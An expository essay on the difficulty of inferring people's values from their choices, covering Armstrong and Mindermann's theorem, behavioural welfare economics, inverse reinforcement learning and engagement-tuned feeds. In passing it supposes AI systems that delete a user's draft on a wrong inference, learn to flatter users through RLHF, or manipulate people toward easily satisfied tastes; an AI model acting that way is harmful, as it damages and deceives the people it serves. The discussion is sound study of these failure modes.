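Scientists often choose the simplest of the theories that fit the same data, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann find that this rule does not exclude a perverse dieter, even though she seems needlessly complicated. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all the dieter's behaviour has 10,000 lines. Any planner and reward that fit her behaviour become such a program once we add a line that applies the planner to the reward, so no pair can be much shorter than 10,000 lines. For the routine explanation, we can use the 10,000 lines as the planner and add a line that sets every reward to zero. For the rational explanation, we can use the same lines to define a reward of 1 for whatever the program does and 0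 for everything else. Both explanations are therefore about as short as any explanation of her behaviour can be.

The explanation we would accept is probably longer than the wrong ones, because it has to specify how much of each action is due to bias. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. To describe a buyer's values fully, we would have to separate the part of each price that reflects her tastes from the part that reflects the number. If that takes another thousand lines, Occam's razor favours a wrong explanation. Even if it takes none, we could reverse both her values and the way she acts on them and predict the same choices. That explanation is longer by only two minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish her values from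 their exact reverse.

Other measures of simplicity don't help much. Counting the program's running time leaves the routine explanation about as simple as before. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude the pairs in the table, but one could build other pairs that meet that requirement.

### What the proof assumes

The length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language where the single character "0" stands for the dieter's true planner and reward, the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by considering only "reasonable" ones, in which steps such as reversing a sign take little code. The restriction is fair because someone would already need to know her values to design a language with that shortcut.

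They conjecture that the true explanation is longer. One of their arguments is that people disagree about what is rational, so a judgment about the dieter depends on who makes it as well as on her behaviour. Another is that nobody has found a simple rule for separating values from biases, despite thousands of years of thought about rationality. This is weaker evidence, because a simple rule could exist and still be hard to find. The result about opposite pairs doesn't depend on the conjecture.

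The proof also treats two explanations as equally good whenever they predict the same behaviour. The shortest program for the dieter might estimate how much pleasure the cake will bring and weigh this against her health. The routine explanation contains the same program, but with nothing in it labelled as a reward. Someone who could read the program might reasonably say that it does contain a reward.

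Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player called Alice. She has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only with one particular pair of cards, but he has been betting confidently. She calls his bet. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by losing, and has judged from his manner that he has the winning pair. The reward she seeks in one case is the exact opposite of the reward she seeks in the other. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it calls when they are good or when they are bad. We would still have to know that the variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that chance, and with a human Alice we would have to interpret a brain. Those who think a preference is a state of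 mind can use such evidence, but those who count only choices cannot.

People often agree when they judge each other's motives. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation, such as what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and compare the problem to David Hume's point that one can't derive what ought to be from what is. Some of these assumptions may come from our own experience. Each of us knows what it is like to give in to temptation, and we suppose that other people resemble us, but we can't infer that resemblance from their behaviour alone.

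### A false belief or a taste for certain bets

Economists had met a similar problem earlier. Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, describe someone who bets on a fair coin:

| Last three flips | She takes | She turns down |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | $85 on heads, $120 on tails | $120 on heads, $90 on tails |
| Tails | $120 on heads, $85 on tails | $90 on heads, $120 on tails |

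The bets she takes pay $102.50 on average, and the ones she turns down pay $105. When she hasn't seen any flips, she chooses the better bets. The obvious explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is due after several heads in a row, but a rational person who enjoys betting on a change would make the same choices. If she instead cares only about her average winnings, she must think the chance of tails after three heads is above 54%.

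Kőszegi and Rabin prefer the false belief as an explanation because it helps to explain other choices. After three heads, she turns down a bet that pays five oranges on heads and five apples on tails, and takes one that pays four apples on heads and four oranges on tails. After three tails, she makes the same choice with the fruits swapped. If she thinks the coin is due to change, she is accepting fewer fruits for what she considers a better chance of oranges. So she likes oranges more, and should take an orange over an apple when no coin is involved. If she just enjoys betting on changes, we can't learn from these bets which fruit she prefers.

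Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, turn this into a general method. An economist first finds choices where the person's preferences are obvious, so that her bets reveal her beliefs. He then compares those beliefs with the facts and uses any error to interpret choices where her preferences are less obvious. The method assumes that her wish for money doesn't depend on how the coin falls. This is very plausible, but her bets can't prove it, because she might make the same bets if she simply liked betting on changes.

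The method can also reveal false beliefs about oneself. Köszegi and Rabin suggest paying people a small sum if they correctly predict their own later choice. If the dieter regularly bets on Monday that she will leave the cake and then eats it, she is wrong about her behaviour, provided the payment is too small to affect what she does. Their 2007 paper cites a study by Giordano and colleagues in which long-time heroin addicts valued a future dose of a heroin substitute. Those who had recently had a dose would pay significantly less than those in withdrawal, although the future situation was the same for both groups. At least one group must have misjudged how much it would want the dose, unless people's present state changes what they value later.

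However, a person can mispredict her own behaviour without being mistaken about what is good for her. The dieter's lost bets show that on Monday she underestimates how much she will want cake. They don't show whether her plan on Monday or her decision to eat cake on Tuesday better reflects her values.

Choices may fail to reveal a person's welfare even if she is perfectly rational. Kőszegi and Rabin consider someone who would be happier without sweets in the house but finds it humiliating to remove them, because that would mean admitting she can't resist them. She keeps the sweets whenever she has the choice, and so does someone who isn't tempted. If a housemate threw the sweets away, only the first person would be better off. Offering each of them a choice between a house with sweets and one without doesn't tell them apart, because the humiliation comes from making that choice.

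Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, adds that a person may have no coherent goals to discover. Someone who chooses by going through a checklist can satisfy the weak axiom, and an economist can fit a utility function to her choices. There may be no true planner and reward for such a person.

### Letting conflicting choices stand

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to assess welfare without separating mistakes from values. They say a person unambiguously chooses A over B if she never chooses B when A is available, whatever the circumstances. A planner deciding on her behalf may then treat A as better for her. If she sometimes chooses A and sometimes B, the planner cannot rank them by this criterion.

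This relation never forms a cycle. Suppose someone unambiguously chose an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry and a cherry over an apple. Offered all three, she could take none of them, because another fruit on the menu would rule out each one. Since people do take something, such a cycle is impossible. Someone whose choices between pairs of fruits do form a cycle might take the apple when offered all three. The apple is then better for her than the banana, and the banana is better than the cherry. But the relation does not rank the apple and the cherry, because she took the cherry when offered only those two and the apple when offered all three.

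Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other standard identifies the better option in more cases without ever contradicting something the person chose. But their standard often identifies neither option as better. The dieter rejects Tuesday's cake on Monday and takes it on Tuesday, so the standard ranks neither option above the other. One could avoid the conflict by describing the options as "cake that she chooses on Tuesday" and "cake that she chooses on Monday". But if an official decides for her, the option becomes "cake that the official chooses", and her own choices provide no evidence about whether that option is better for her.

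An official who wants a verdict can exclude some choices. He might ignore what a woman chose on Tuesday because she was tempted, or what she chose on Monday because she was thinking about cake too abstractly. Bernheim and Rangel allow such exclusions but concede that choices alone can't determine which ones to make. Their standard also detects conflict only where choices differ. If someone smokes at every opportunity while wishing she could stop, the standard implies that smoking is better for her. It therefore assumes that officials should respect choices and that someone has correctly decided which choices to respect.

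### Assuming a particular bias

If we know how a person goes wrong, we can correct for it. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that infers preferences, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting together, from the route a simulated person takes through a small town to find somewhere to eat. Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the shop and reaches the café. Someone who just wanted a doughnut would probably have gone to another doughnut shop, which was closer to where they started. Alice seems not to have foreseen the temptation, whereas Beth did.

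In another test, a person ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once. A model without discounting inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. The researchers' program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, which is only slightly better than even but the opposite of what counting her visits would suggest.

Evans and colleagues also showed 120 people earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café, then asked them to rate explanations of Alice's and Beth's routes. Participants gave the highest ratings to the explanations that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. This shows that the program's inferences about temptation are much like people's. If people's shared assumptions were wrong, the program's inferences would match theirs and also be wrong.

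The program assumes that hyperbolic discounting is a bias and that the undiscounted numbers are what the person values. The dieter's behaviour may confirm the numbers 6 and 10 and the discount formula, but it can't show that she ought to count Wednesday's health as fully as Tuesday's pleasure. Someone who thinks that caring more about today is part of her values would accept the same formula and advise her to eat the cake.

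*More Than Irrational* (2025) explains irrational behaviour by imperfect memory and describes an efficient way to infer the details of a person's memory limits from what they do. It assumes that both the person and the observer know how the world works, and that the observer has roughly the right model of the person's memory.

A known bias can reveal more than rational behaviour would. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two prizes lie close to a hole. A rational person keeps away whichever prize is larger, so her choice doesn't show which one she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger prize. Similarly, *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that it is easier to learn how someone weighs two kinds of error when she decides under uncertainty. A doctor who sees only obvious cases treats the sick and sends the healthy home,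 however much she dreads missing an illness. Her decisions in doubtful cases show how she weighs a missed illness against an unnecessary treatment. The paper shows that these preferences can be learned even if the decision-maker isn't optimal.

*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) claims that an observer can recover the values behind a choice in fine detail from the choice itself. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, because an observer who starts with a model of how people choose has already limited the possible planners and can then learn a lot about the reward from the choices. If the model is wrong, he may recover the wrong values in equally fine detail.

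### Learning the bias from other tasks

Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early and works late into the night, but still misses the deadline because she underestimated how long it would take. An observer who attributes her behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing at night, and a program that acted on this conclusion might delete her draft so that she could write it again.

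Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments. This isn't enough by itself, because someone who always minimises her reward also plans the same way everywhere. So they also assumed either that the observer knows the person's reward in some tasks or that the person is close to rational.

If researchers know a person's rewards in some tasks, they first train a neural network on those tasks to learn how she plans. They then keep the network fixed and search for rewards that would make it behave as she does in the other tasks. Kőszegi and Rabin used the same idea when they learned about the gambler's fallacy from bets on money and applied what they learned to bets on fruit.

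Learning the planner gave better rewards than assuming the wrong bias in tests on simulated people with various biases. But the network was only an approximate planner, and its errors far outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. An exact model of rational planning did better even when it was slightly wrong about the person. A better neural network than those of 2019 could change these results, but it couldn't show that the assumptions hold. Shah and colleagues doubt that people have the same biases in different kinds of tasks, so an observer who learns how someone plans a journey may be wrong about how she plans a diet.

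The same problem arises when people rate language models' answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) criticises earlier methods that give less weight to every rating made in situations where people tend to be biased. If most raters believe a confident but false answer, such a method also discounts the few who noticed the error. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) points out that standard training treats the user as if she knew everything. If she approves of answers that confirm her beliefs, the model learns to flatter her. The paper proposes detecting such biases by intervening, using techniques that other researchers developed for tampering with a learner's rewards.

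### The cost of a slightly wrong model

No model of human choice is exactly right, and even a very small departure of behaviour from the assumed model can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) showed this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, where they worked out how far behaviour can depart from the model before the error exceeds a given limit.

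Suppose someone's choices follow the logit model with a precision of 1, and drinking bleach is 20 units worse for her than drinking water. The model gives her about a one in 500 million chance of choosing the bleach. But once in a thousand times she picks up the wrong bottle without looking. An observer who doesn't allow for such slips will infer that bleach is only ln 999, or about 6.9, units worse than water. He would infer the same if the true difference were 1,000. A program that used his estimate would accept a risk of poisoning her at least three times too high, even though his model is wrong about only one choice in a thousand.

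An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), looks for the exact conditions under which each standard model tolerates errors. An observer could use such conditions to work out how good his model needs to be. To use them as a guarantee, he also has to know how far his model is from the way the person really chooses. By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, he can't learn this from her behaviour without further assumptions.

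### Asking people about their choices

We could also ask the dieter whether she made a mistake. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) tested this method and two others for finding choices that don't serve a person's own goals. Its experiments included more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. Some tasks involved gambles. Others looked like gambles but paid a fixed sum that the participant could calculate, so the researchers knew which answers were wrong.

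The first method tested whether people understood the facts of a task. Failing the test was a good predictor of a bad choice, but a substantial share of the errors came from people who passed.

Another method was to ask people how confident they were, but low confidence turned out to be a poor sign of a mistake. People often said they were unsure because they liked both options about equally, or because the gamble might not pay off, a doubt a person can have even when she is certain that the bet is right for her.

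The researchers also checked whether people treated riskless tasks the same way as the gambles. If people avoid a small gamble and make the corresponding error when nothing is at risk, their caution might come from confusion rather than a dislike of risk. The pattern appeared in both kinds of task, but mostly because some participants thought the riskless tasks were risky. It largely disappeared among those who understood the riskless tasks.

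The two newer methods point to opposite answers on whether the people in Rabin's argument are mistaken to refuse small bets. Comparing the tasks suggested that refusing such bets is a mistake, whereas the reports of confidence suggested that accepting them is. The first method assumes that similar behaviour has a similar cause, and the second assumes that low confidence signals a bad decision.

Deliberation may give better evidence than a quick report. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about Allais's choices, then presented arguments that one of the answers was the rational one. Some people changed their minds. If people see their values more clearly after hearing arguments, their later answers are more trustworthy. But a persuasive argument can mislead, and other studies have found that the order of questions affects the attitudes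 people report. The dieter's considered opinion could therefore depend on whether somebody first asked her about her health or her favourite foods.

### Feeds tuned to clicks

Social media companies face this problem when they decide what to show people. They can see what users click on and how long they stay, but many users regret the time they spend. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models users whose choices in the moment conflict with what they want, and a company that wants to serve these users but observes only their behaviour.

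A simplified example shows what can happen. A user opens an app to see news from her friends. The first post is worth 10 to her, and each further post costs her 1 because she has better things to do. After each post there is some chance that she goes on reading without thinking. She is more careful about opening the app, and does so only if she expects the visit to be worth more than zero:

| Chance of reading on | Average posts per visit | Average value of a visit |
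|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 9 |
| 80% | 5 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 1 |
| 95% | 20 | −9 |

As the company makes the posts harder to resist, she reads more and benefits less. At 95%, visiting is no longer worthwhile, so she deletes the app. The company's figures improve steadily until she leaves. If each further post were worth 1 to her instead of −1, the same increase in reading would leave her better off, and the company couldn't tell from the number of posts she read which was happening. Kleinberg and colleagues show that both cases can occur with the same content, depending on how the company changes the mix.

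The example treats opening the app as a considered choice and reading on as a lapse. The same behaviour could also be explained by supposing that she enjoys every post and overestimates the drawbacks of a visit when she decides whether to open the app. Asking her might help to tell which explanation is right.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli and colleagues surveyed Twitter users to compare the posts the platform's ranking selected for them with the most recent posts from accounts they followed. The ranking, which was optimized for clicks and similar reactions, showed more angry posts and more hostility towards political opponents. Users said these posts made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer the political posts the ranking selected. Ranking by what users said they wanted reduced the hostility,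 but may also have shown them more posts they agreed with.

This is good evidence that clicks and stated wishes differ. Concluding that the clicks are the mistake requires trusting the statements more than the clicks. That seems reasonable when people say a post made them feel worse, since they are reporting an experience they just had. It is less certain when they say what they would like to read, because they may name the newspaper they think they ought to prefer.

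A feed can also change the behaviour that the company uses as evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann consider advertisements that manipulate people into buying a product. A program could explain the sales by inferring either that the buyers like the product or that the advertisements have overridden their unchanged values. If it gives even a small probability to the first explanation, the action it rates highest may be to push people towards tastes that are very easy to satisfy.

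### Giving up preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), propose that designers stop trying to make AI systems satisfy people's preferences. They argue that a preference ranking leaves out much of what people mean by their values, such as the difference between a broken promise and a bad meal, and that some values may not be comparable on a single scale. They also point out that expected utility theory provides no standard for which preferences are acceptable. In their view, an AI system should meet standards appropriate to its social role, as we expect of a doctor or a teacher, and the people it affects should negotiate those standards.

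An assistant that followed this proposal wouldn't need to find the dieter's true reward function. It could remind her of Monday's vow if she had asked it to, tell her honestly what is in the cake, and leave the decision to her. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't apply to these rules, because nobody infers them from her behaviour.

But people who negotiate the rules will still disagree about mistakes and values. If she tells the assistant on Tuesday to stop reminding her, for instance, some will say that it should protect the plan she made calmly, and others that she is entitled to change her mind. The proposal assumes that they can agree. Its advantage is that they would argue about it openly, whereas a programmer who assumes hyperbolic discounting has already decided that Monday's plan should take priority.
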